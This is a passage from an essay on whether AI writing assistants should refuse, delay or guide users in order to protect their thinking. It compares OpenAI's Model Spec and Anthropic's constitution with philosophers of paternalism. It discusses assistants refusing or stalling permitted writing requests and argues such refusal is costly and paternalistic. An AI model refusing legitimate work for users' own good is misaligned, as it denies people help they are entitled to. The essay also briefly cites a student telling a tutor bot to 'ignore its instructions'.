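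In a later passage of the constitution, on complacency and dependence, Anthropic accepts that people depend on sources they can't check, as they already do with doctors and encyclopedias. But it wants those sources to be reliable and people's trust to respond to how reliable they are. Trust did not respond this way in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, where people usually followed the chatbot even when it was wrong. The passage is mainly about false beliefs and offers less protection for skill. A student could have good reasons to trust a reliable assistant and still never learn to build an argument.

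### Defaults that users can override

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) aims to maximize users' autonomy and their ability to customize the assistant, as far as this is safe and feasible.

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, rank highest, and no user or developer can override them. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by those of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. Guidelines rank lowest, and users can override them through context alone. For example, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. OpenAI puts as many instructions as possible at this lowest level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

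Under one of OpenAI's guidelines, the assistant should assume by default that a user's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. If a conversation seems to conflict with those goals, the assistant should note this briefly and respectfully, then accept the user's decision. Anthropic instead wants Claude to look for some sign that the user wants to learn. The difference may be small in practice, because OpenAI also says that the assistant should simply help with the task in most situations, and a student who writes "due in an hour, just the essay" has probably overridden the guideline.

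OpenAI illustrates this guideline with a user who is tired of missing promotions, plans to quit the next day and asks for a resignation letter. The user has previously told the assistant that saving for a home and having a stable income are priorities. OpenAI approves of a reply that pauses before drafting the letter, points out the conflict and suggests other options. It marks a reply that just supplies the letter as a violation.

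Pausing is more intrusive than a brief note, because the user has to ask again to get the letter. But the pause protects the user's savings, not their practice at writing letters. The assistant also relies on goals the user had stated, and it will rarely know as much about a student.

OpenAI's closest example to the eulogy is a user who wants help writing a Valentine's card to a husband. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask about the tone and any special memories, and it counts an immediate generic card as a violation. The son's request calls for the same kind of question. OpenAI's reason is that a generic card would not help the user much, so the question is meant to improve the card, and any thinking it prompts about the marriage is a side effect.

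For most requests, OpenAI prefers the assistant to attempt the task straight away and say what further information would help. It also tells the assistant to favor something immediately usable, such as a complete email, over a partial version that leaves the user more work. This suits the tenant. But that preference was part of the Model Spec's guidance on style, much of which OpenAI retired in 2026, so it may no longer apply.

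OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree on editing. When a user asks the assistant to translate, reformat or otherwise transform a text, OpenAI wants the assistant to change only what the user asked it to change. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a small addition to code that appears to contain a bug. The assistant should make the addition, leave the apparent bug in place and tell the user about it.

OpenAI also regards forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy, and it forbids the assistant to steer users toward its own agenda. On contested questions, the assistant should present several views by default but argue for one side if the user asks. This default may partly explain the neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, where people used an OpenAI model. Presenting several views protects students from adopting the assistant's thesis, but it can also leave their essays with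 no thesis at all.

OpenAI is strictest about emotional dependence. The assistant may not form any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships, and users cannot override this rule. If a user asks whether to break up with a partner, the assistant should leave the decision to the user and help them think about what has changed. The closest rule for essays, on learning and self-improvement, is only a guideline.

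### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates that were largely about teenagers. In December 2025, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, many of whom presumably use ChatGPT for schoolwork. Its summary of these principles covers dangers such as self-harm and substance misuse but does not mention homework.

A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. The company reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added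 defaults on supporting human agency.

Strengthening an ability is more ambitious than respecting a choice. An assistant that writes a student's essay on request respects the student's choice but probably does little to strengthen their understanding of the subject. Taken literally, the new value is a reason to at least offer the student some guidance.

The revised text also limits how far the assistant should go. A passage quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* warns against aiming only for immediate approval, which makes a model of little use in cases its users did not foresee, and against privately deciding what people "really" want, which undermines their agency. OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the sender might later regret. When appropriate, the model can point out what the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, but it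 must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as their actual decision.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both appeal to reflection, but in different ways. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI wants its model to give the person a chance to reflect and then follow their decision. OpenAI's approach requires less guesswork, but it interrupts people, who would soon tire of being asked to reflect before every email.

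Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one, both philosophically and practically. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email fits this criticism fairly well, since most people can see why a pause might help. It is much harder to decide what to do when a tired student with a deadline asks for an essay but could use the practice. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI still relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character. Rules make it easier to specify what a model should do and notice when it does something else, while judgment can take more of the student's situation into account if the model knows about it.

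### Guidance that schools or students choose

Both companies let organizations that build on their models set stricter rules than the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a mathematics tutor that may give hints but not solutions. A ninth-grade student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The assistant should keep giving hints, because the developer's instructions outrank the student's. Askell and colleagues similarly want Claude to follow such organizations' restrictions when there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them. A university could therefore provide a writing tutor that never produces an essay, although its students could get one from another chatbot.

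Students can also choose guidance themselves. In 2025, Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude, OpenAI a study mode for ChatGPT, and Google Guided Learning for Gemini. All three lead users through a subject with questions and small steps instead of giving a full answer at once. Turning on one of these modes shows that the user wants to learn, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it.

Students can leave an optional mode whenever the work gets hard, and the chess trial suggests that many would. Such a mode also does nothing for students who never turn it on, who may be the ones who delegate most. Few controlled studies have tested these modes so far, and the Turkish mathematics trial is only a rough guide, because a general study mode has no answer key for a new essay question.

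### How often OpenAI's models follow its rules

Neither company claims that its models always behave as it intends. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tried to measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They divided it into 225 points and tested these with 596 short conversations, each with a note describing a compliant reply. In one, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so the model must write only one to comply.

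Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a reply as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7, which means that at least three of the five scores were 6 or 7.

| OpenAI model | Compliant replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

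The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, though some of it is expected because the Model Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is too small to mean much with 596 conversations. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own replies, and a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble what it would write. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading notes against human judgments of sample replies, which makes gross errors less likely but does not rule out this bias.

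Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. The scores are even less informative about the student's request, because the test averages fewer than three conversations per point, too few to show how reliably a model handles any single rule, such as the one about users' long-term goals. The test also predates the October 2026 revision and its new defaults on agency. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6.2, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* dates to November 2026.

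### Benchmarks of support for agency

Researchers outside these companies have tested more directly whether models support users' agency. HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues published in 2025, covers six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, avoiding attempts to manipulate the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. The researchers used language models to simulate 3,000 user requests, 500 for each behavior. A grading model then scored the replies by deducting points for listed faults. The deductions show why a reply scored badly, but the score depends on which faults the researchers listed and how many points they deducted for each.

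HumanAgencyBench found low to moderate support for users' agency overall, with large differences between developers and between behaviors. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, possibly because a model that readily raises concerns can help users think but can also push its own values on them. More capable models did not consistently support agency more, so developers can't assume that the problem will disappear as models improve.

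The learning test is the most relevant to the student, but its simulated users ask the model not to give them the answer. Almost anyone would consider it a failure if the model ignored that explicit request, including someone who thinks assistants should never interfere with their users' choices. A high score would show that a model honors requests for guidance, but not how it treats a student who just wants an essay, or whether guiding that student would be right.

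A low score on this test would be a serious problem for any assistant that offers guidance, because a student who asks for questions and gets an essay misses the practice and has their choice ignored. Developers could fix this without settling any dispute about paternalism.

ImpactBench, a benchmark from October 2026, also gave models low scores on agency but urges caution about these results. Any single score of this kind warrants caution, because a grader needs to know what the user wanted to judge whether a reply supported their agency. The same finished letter would serve the tenant's aims but might undermine the student's learning.

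### Rules and behavior in ordinary writing

A fairer test of the companies' rules on editing would use ordinary requests from writers. The studies described earlier come close, and their results don't fit the rules well. A Claude model reversed a student's reasoning during a grammar revision, and models from both companies removed first-person pronouns from stories even when van Nuenen had told them to preserve the author's voice. Neither test used a plain request for corrections, and the first involved a model much older than Anthropic's constitution. Still, both companies clearly want their models to alter writing less than these models did.

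There is a similar gap for reliance in Sharma and colleagues' records. People who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted had not relied on it in a way they endorsed on reflection. The conversations took place a month before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't be used to judge whether it has helped. They do illustrate why the standard is difficult to train for, since users' immediate ratings can miss later regret.

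Developers also adjust their models for convenience, which can work against reflection. In March 2026, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking as delivering what users ask for with less back and forth. That month it also reduced "teaser-style" endings in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as sentences beginning "If you want…". Most users probably welcomed both changes, and the tenant has no use for a teaser. But asking the son a question before writing the eulogy adds back and forth, and an offer to help him build one from his own memories might well begin with "If you want". Training a model to drop such phrases could easily remove useful offers along with the annoying ones.

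GPT-5.4 Thinking could also show users a plan before it finished its answer, so that they could redirect it while it worked. In a long piece of writing, this lets people influence the structure without answering questions first. But a student in a hurry can ignore the plan, and showing it may not make people think much about it unless the assistant also asks about its assumptions, as in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment.

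## Is protecting a user's thinking paternalistic?

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn their models against paternalism but also want them to consider users' longer-term interests. These aims can conflict when a tired student asks for a finished essay. Philosophers have argued about similar conflicts for more than 150 years. Most of that debate concerns legal questions, such as whether a state may make people wear seat belts or stop them gambling purely for their own good.

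### Force, persuasion and an unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult, through legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion, only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant". He did not object to reasoning with people who were making a mistake, or even pleading with them.

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1971), found two arguments against paternalism in Mill. The first is that outsiders know and care less about a person's life than the person does, so they usually interfere badly. This supports only a presumption against interfering, since outsiders are sometimes right. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable even when the choice is unwise. Dworkin considered this argument stronger but noticed that it permits some interference, because a restriction can preserve a person's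 ability to choose later. Mill himself accepted such a restriction when he agreed that the law should not enforce a contract in which people sell themselves into slavery.

Dworkin later defined paternalism more exactly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. An act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will promote the other person's welfare, interests or values.

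Mill would let a passer-by seize someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they presumably don't want to fall into the river. If they hear the warning and still want to cross, Mill would let them. Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, generalized from this example that others may interfere when a choice is not really voluntary, perhaps because the person is misinformed or very upset. He also allowed interference for long enough to find out whether a choice is voluntary. Philosophers now usually call this soft paternalism. Hard paternalism also permits overriding the informed, voluntary choices of competent adults.

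### Informing, nudging, delaying and refusing

An assistant that declines to write may not be interfering with anyone's liberty. Dworkin discusses a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money and leaves that child's share with a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it's hard to say the father restricted the child's liberty. Likewise, a student whose assistant refuses to write an essay can write it alone or open another chatbot.

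But a refusal can still be paternalistic in a milder sense. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, says the essence of paternalism is overriding a person's own view of what is good for them. An assistant that refuses to write an essay so that the student will learn does this, though with far less force than a law.

| What the assistant does | What happens to the user's choice | Type of influence |
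|---|---|---|
| Writes the text, in the user's voice if asked | The assistant carries it out | None |
| Writes it and mentions another way of working | The assistant carries it out and adds an option | Informing |
| Presents guided drafting first, with the full text one click away | Both options remain, but one is more prominent | Nudging |
| Asks a question before it writes | The user waits, and may have to answer | Delaying |
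| Gives only questions or an outline | The assistant overrides it | Refusing |

The same question can be paternalistic or not, depending on its purpose. If a son asks an assistant to write a eulogy, asking him for material the eulogy needs is part of the task, but a question meant only to make him think is paternalistic because it delays him for his own good. The delay is slight if he can reply "just write it", but much more serious if the assistant won't write until he answers.

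Informing someone is hardly paternalistic. Dworkin doesn't count laws that make lenders disclose their true interest rates as paternalistic, since they only give people information they would want for their decision. He also doubts that most nudges fit his definition. A nudge changes how options appear without removing any or making them much harder to choose, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level. Critics object that nudges often work without people noticing. An assistant could avoid this problem by saying why it shows the guided option first, and the nudge might still work. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default had just as much effect after people learned it was meant to influence them.

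Deception would be worse than an open refusal. An assistant could tell the son that it can't write eulogies, or give him a weak draft so that he rewrites it. Either might lead him to write a better eulogy himself. But he could not object to the interference or look for help elsewhere, because he would not know that the assistant had withheld anything.

### The case for protection

Mill objected to compulsion partly because he valued independent thought. He wrote that mental powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". He also imagined machines in human form that could build houses, try legal cases and even say prayers, and thought that replacing people with them would be a considerable loss. Someone who shares Mill's view has reason to worry about an assistant that can do much of a user's thinking.

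People's immediate wishes can also conflict with their longer-term aims. Dworkin admitted that he often left his seat belt unfastened, although he judged the risks much as everyone else did. He thought interference was easier to justify in such cases than when a person has different values, because it helps people do what they already think best. A student who wants to write well but asks for a finished essay at midnight may be in the same position. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes such conflicts using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. The student wants the finished essay but may also wish they wanted to write it themselves.

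Developers can easily train an assistant to satisfy only the first desire. Liu and colleagues argue that systems optimized for immediate helpfulness may weaken their users' long-term abilities. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about training on users' preferences, since people may prefer quick answers to real understanding. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, who offers judgment as well as following instructions. The client still makes the final decision, an arrangement they call "scaffolded autonomy".

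In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose that people hand over their independence to AI in many small steps, none of which feels like a loss. By the time someone notices, working alone may have become difficult. If this is right, a student would never have a good reason to stop at any one essay, although the whole series might do real damage. The theory fits some evidence from other skills, such as a study in which people who had relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory when navigating without it. But Margondai and colleagues accept that several of the studies they draw on cannot rule out other explanations.

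Designers have to choose some default, and people tend to keep the one they are given. Far more employees save for retirement when their employer enrolls them automatically, even though they can easily opt out. Defenders of friction (features that deliberately slow people down or make them do more) argue that instant text is also a design choice. Xu, Shen and colleagues (*Cognitive Agency Surrender*, 2026) used software to classify 1,223 papers on AI and human-computer interaction, and found that 67.3 percent of those from early 2026 treated ease of use as the goal. They distinguish useless friction, such as a cluttered menu, from friction that prompts analysis, such as showing a user two AI systems that disagree. They accept that people looking up simple facts are better off without friction.

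Even a strong right to be left alone might give way when the interference is tiny and the benefit very large. Arneson calls an absolute ban on paternalism "fanaticism" for this reason. If a ten-second question could save someone's ability to reason, forbidding it on principle would be strange.

These arguments are persuasive, but they support some responses much better than others. Doctors and lawyers mostly give advice, and a lawyer who refused to draft a contract in order to teach the client some law would soon lose their business. The argument from defaults also has a gap, because a person who types "write my complaint" has already made a choice, unlike students walking past cafeteria shelves. Designers have to decide what the request leaves open, such as whether to mention another way of working, but they don't have to treat the request itself as undecided.

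### The right to neglect a skill

Many adults have given up skills such as mental arithmetic or map reading, and few people think that anyone should have stopped them. In *Legal Paternalism*, Feinberg (1971) favored reading Mill as defending personal sovereignty, the right of people to choose for themselves even when they choose badly. On that view, a columnist may let an assistant take over first drafts even if her writing gets worse, and others should not interfere.

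Defenders of protection can reply that a choice is fully voluntary only if the person knows what is at stake, and many users don't, as the Turkish mathematics trial showed. Feinberg imagined a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. The state may protect the patient if he wrongly believes the drug is safe, but it should usually leave the decision to him if he knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it. Similarly, a student who says "this won't affect my writing" may be making a factual mistake, while one who says "I'll learn less, but I need to sleep" understands the tradeoff.

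When people don't know about a risk, the obvious remedy is to tell them. Feinberg thought that the state should keep reminding smokers of the medical facts, but that banning cigarettes would wrongly put its judgment of what is worthwhile above theirs. But warnings need evidence. The bridge in Mill's example was known to be unsafe, whereas no experiment has shown that experienced writers lose their skill by using an assistant. An assistant would therefore misinform the columnist if it warned that their skill was certain to decline.

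Mistakes about what helps people learn also undermine the case for protection. In the cover-letter experiment, a designer who withheld the AI examples to protect people's skills would have taught them less. Dworkin would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and nobody has met that burden for refusing to write an ordinary letter.

Under Feinberg's more detailed test, whether a risk is reasonable depends on how likely and serious the harm is, how likely and valuable the goal is, and whether there is a safer way to reach it. The tenant risks losing a little practice and could gain a working boiler, and the main alternative is to spend an evening writing. The student risks losing more and has safer alternatives, such as asking for comments on an outline. But Feinberg stressed that only the person can say how valuable the goal is to them, so a student with a sick parent and three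 deadlines may reasonably give up the practice.

People also need practice in deciding what to delegate. Mill believed people develop judgment only by making choices, and Feinberg warned that adults who are treated as children will in time become like children. If an assistant always decides when its users should think for themselves, they could become worse at making that decision. Mill excluded children from his principle, and few people object when a school makes a 13-year-old write without help. But Feinberg thought even children need more freedom after a certain age, or they will never learn to handle it.

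### What a detector would get wrong

An assistant usually knows very little about the person making a request. Mill thought that when the public interferes in people's private lives, it probably does so "wrongly, and in the wrong place". Even software that was fairly good at identifying the people who would welcome guidance would often be mistaken, as a simple example with invented numbers shows.

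Suppose 100 people ask for a letter, and 10 of them would rather draft it themselves. A detector classifies people correctly 80 percent of the time. It flags 8 of the 10, and also 18 of the other 90:

18 / (8 + 18) = 0.69

So 69 percent of the assistant's interventions are mistaken. The detector classifies most people correctly, but there are nine times as many people who simply want the letter as people who don't, so false flags outnumber correct ones.

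How much this matters depends on what the assistant does when it flags someone. Suppose a mistaken refusal makes someone spend 30 minutes writing, while a one-line offer of guidance takes five seconds to read. Suppose also that half the people who would rather write the letter themselves accept the offer.

| | Refuse to write | Write the letter and add an offer |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged by mistake | 18 | 18 |
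| Total time they lose | 9 hours | 90 seconds |
| People who draft their own letter as they would prefer | At most 8 | 4 |
| Time others lose for each of them | At least 67 minutes | 23 seconds |

Refusing reaches at most twice as many of the people it is meant to help, but it burdens everyone else 360 times as much. Its benefit is also smaller than the table suggests, because some people would open another chatbot if refused.

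The detector would have to be 90 percent accurate for half of its interventions to be right, and almost 99 percent accurate for nine out of ten to be right. The setting matters as much as the detector's accuracy. If 60 of 100 people on a writing course would rather draft for themselves, the original detector flags 48 of them and 8 of the other 40, so only one intervention in seven is mistaken. A university therefore has much better grounds for using a guided tutor than a company has for refusing to write letters for the general public.

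Dworkin considers the more general problem of telling justified from unjustified interference. If nobody can do this reliably, people who judge rules by their consequences should neither adopt a rule that permits interference nor try to judge case by case. That seems right for refusals, but the detector hardly matters for offers, because the assistant could make the same offer to all 100 people without one. This would reach everyone who might want it and take a total of seven and a half minutes from the other 90 people.

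But small interruptions also add up for people who don't want guidance. A housing officer who writes 40 letters a week would read the same offer about 2,000 times a year. An assistant that remembered a refusal could stop repeating the offer without assuming anything about the officer's character.

### Who decides what flourishing is

Even an assistant that knew its users well would be applying standards chosen by a company. Krook worries that a future AI could act in everyone's best interests and still place humanity under a "conservatorship", the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone judged unable to make them. An assistant that decides how much thinking is good for its users would also be acting as their guardian, though in a much smaller way.

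Companies also have their own interests. Guiding a user through writing a letter takes a longer conversation than writing it for them, so it could raise usage figures. Refusing could save computing costs. Users who are told that the added difficulty is for their benefit can't easily check whether that's true.

Doctors and lawyers have fiduciary duties, such as loyalty and confidentiality, because they hold power over patients and clients who cannot easily monitor them. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want to impose such duties on AI that interprets brain signals. The case for imposing them on writing tools is weaker, because people can at least read an assistant's draft. But a company that wants its assistant to hold back like a good mentor should first accept some of a mentor's obligations, perhaps starting with a duty to put the user's interests before the company's.

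Laukkonen and colleagues take the objection seriously and want individuals and communities to decide which goals an AI system pursues. They contrast this "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition". In their view, people should be able to choose an AI that simply follows instructions or one that supports their long-term development. This is a good answer, because guidance that people have agreed to is not paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, but it gives up much of what a defender of uninvited protection might want.

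A company can sell a tutor that never writes essays, since its customers know what they are choosing. It has much less justification for making a general assistant refuse, mid-conversation, to write the letter a user came for.

### Who bears the burden of friction

The same extra work is much harder for some people than for others. Writing another paragraph might take the columnist two minutes and someone with dyslexia half an hour. A tenant writing in a second language may understand the dispute perfectly but struggle to answer three questions about it in English. The interviews about cognitive impairment showed that such questions exhaust some people and help others.

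That difference is a reason to let people choose rather than assume that disabled people never want help with their own thinking. Someone recovering from a stroke may badly want to practise finding words. Second-language writers may be learning the language or may just need their text corrected, and an assistant can't tell which from their grammar.

If skipping the questions required an exemption, people might have to tell a company about a disability, or the assistant might infer one from their spelling. Letting anyone skip them without giving a reason avoids both problems. Some people who might have benefited from the questions will skip them too, but that seems better than making the others explain themselves.

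### Ghostwriters and extended minds

People have long had others write for them. Politicians deliver speeches that speechwriters wrote, and managers sign letters that secretaries drafted. Nobody expects a secretary to refuse to draft a letter so that the manager can practise writing. It would be odd to hold an AI assistant to a stricter standard just because it is software.

Margondai and colleagues give three reasons for treating AI differently from earlier aids such as writing and calculators, which also caused alarm when they were new. AI can replace judgment itself, companies often design it to be used as much as possible, and personalized systems learn about their users while those users practise less. The first and third reasons don't distinguish an assistant from a politician's speechwriter, who also exercises judgment and learns how the politician thinks. The incentive to increase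 use is a better reason, though a speechwriter paid by the hour has a similar incentive.

Price and availability matter more. Few people could afford a ghostwriter, and those who could afford one still wrote most of their own notes and messages. An assistant is available for every message, at almost no cost. So the comparison shows that there is nothing wrong with delegating a letter or a speech, but it is weak evidence about the effects of delegating almost everything.

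A more radical objection is that the user hasn't handed over any thinking. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful information in a notebook and consults it when needed. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so counts as part of his mind. If an assistant is part of a writer's mind in the same way, testing the writer without it is like testing Otto without his notebook. Withholding text would then interfere with the writer's own thinking.

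The comparison is plausible for some uses. A columnist's notes, searchable through an assistant, are quite like Otto's notebook. But Otto had already accepted the information he wrote down, whereas an assistant's draft may contain a thesis that the student has never considered. Clark and Chalmers also emphasized that Otto trusts his notebook automatically. When people trusted a chatbot that way in the puzzle experiment, they adopted its mistakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Heersmink's more modest view that language models are cognitive artifacts that change how people and technology divide mental work. On this view, the student can ask whether the division is a good one. And even if an assistant were part of the student's mind, the student might still want to be able to think without it in an exam.

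### Endorsement on reflection

Anthropic wants Claude to accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. To apply this standard, someone has to judge what the person would conclude and when they would conclude it, even though the standard seems to avoid paternalism by appealing to the person's own judgment instead of the company's.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far people still support what happened when they judge it by their preferences at some later point. Their endorsement therefore depends on which point is chosen, and no choice is obviously right. A student may be grateful for an AI-written essay the next morning, regret it in the exam, and not care either way ten years later when working as a nurse.

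Arneson, explaining Feinberg's position, denies that later approval makes an interference any less paternalistic. He gives the example of young people who choose to smoke because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers usually regret having started. An opponent of hard paternalism holds that the choice still belongs to the young, so overriding it for the sake of their older selves would wrongly take it from them. Dworkin gives later approval more weight for children, describing a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see their wisdom, but a company that makes the same wager about adults is treating them as children.

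What an assistant does can also affect what people later approve of. Margondai and colleagues predict "preference inversion", in which some people eventually experience their dependence on AI as a preference. These people would approve of the reliance that produced their preference. Likewise, a student forced to write every essay alone might come to love writing and be grateful for having been forced. If later approval were enough, almost any treatment that changed people's values thoroughly could be justified.

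OpenAI's approach of asking people to reflect has a different problem, because reflection can shape preferences as well as reveal them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on earlier research suggesting that people form their preferences in new situations by reflecting. A son who has never thought about how to write a eulogy may have no settled view for an assistant to predict. If the assistant asks whether he wants to "find his own words", the wording pushes him toward saying yes.

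Appeals to what someone would want on "reflection" can also conceal the interferer's own values. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judging people's choices by a standard within their own outlook, which can include their "true" or "ideal" self, from judging them by a wholly external standard. The more an assistant idealizes the person, the harder it is to tell the two standards apart in practice. A prediction of what a student would want after a good night's sleep may be about the student, but a prediction of what they would want if perfectly wise mostly describes what the designer thinks is wise.

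Even a correct prediction would not give an assistant permission to act on it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on AI advisors, participants were more likely to opt out when the advisor's role gave it more autonomy. A person might not want an advisor to act for them even if its decisions and reasons matched their values. A student may agree that practice would be good for them and still resent an assistant that enforces it.

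Asking what users would endorse on reflection is more useful for limiting what developers do than for justifying interference with users. It gives developers a reason not to encourage reliance that people regret. Developers should also apply this test to the protections they add. Before they add a question to every essay request, they should find out whether people who had to answer it were glad to be asked, including those who gave up and left. Surveying only the students who stayed would overstate support for the question.

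### Harm to other people

Some reasons for limiting what an assistant writes concern harm to other people rather than the user's good. If a course forbids AI-written essays, a student who hands one in misleads the teacher and may gain an unfair advantage over classmates. Mill's principle permits interference to prevent harm to others, so a university can enforce such a rule without settling whether writing the essay would have taught the student anything.

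These reasons call for different evidence. To refuse on the university's behalf, an assistant would need to know that the essay is for a course and that the course forbids the help. A novelist who needs a bad undergraduate essay for a character might type the same request. Universities often have both reasons for a rule, but strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for the other. For example, evidence that a student is cheating does not show that the student would learn by writing alone.

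The loss of variety among texts also harms other people, and no writer can prevent it alone. Dworkin discusses a similar case, a legal limit on working hours. Employees might all prefer shorter hours, but none can risk cutting their own while everyone else keeps working. A law that limits everyone's hours carries out their judgment instead of overruling it.

Nobody has shown that writers want such a limit, and the tenant probably doesn't mind sending a letter that resembles other tenants' letters. Mill valued eccentricity and thought that merely refusing to follow custom served society, but he did not propose to make anyone eccentric. A less intrusive remedy is for developers to train models to produce more varied drafts, which asks nothing extra of users. Dworkin thought that a society should always use the least restrictive way of achieving its aim, even if it is expensive. On that principle,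 the developer is responsible for keeping eulogies varied before the son is.

### Limits that users set for themselves

Some people want more protection than an offer of guidance provides. The chess students knew that asking for the best move would hurt their play, and asked anyway. An offer does little for people who would accept it one day and skip it another.

Dworkin's model for such cases is Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they had sailed past the Sirens. When he begged for release, they were entitled to refuse, because he had foreseen that change of mind. A student could tell an assistant in September not to write any essays until June. If the student demanded one in March, the assistant would be following the student's own instructions by refusing.

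A gentler tool would only show people how they use AI. Alam's self-assessment asks people about their use of AI in reasoning, creative work, learning and communication over the previous two weeks, so that they can see their habits and change them if they want to. Someone who finds that they no longer write even to close friends without AI might stop using it for personal messages but keep using it for work email.

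Odysseus knew what the temptation would be and when it would end, but the student in March may have a new reason to drop the limit, such as an illness in the family or a change of course. The assistant can't easily tell a better judgment from a weak moment. Dworkin suggested a waiting period for decisions that people might make in a passing state of mind, and one would work here too, though the stakes are much lower. The student could cancel the limit at any time, but the change would take effect the next day. Someone with a good reason would lose a day at most, and someone who was merely tired would probably have written the essay or gone to bed by then. If a day is too long, the student could choose a one-hour wait when setting the limit.
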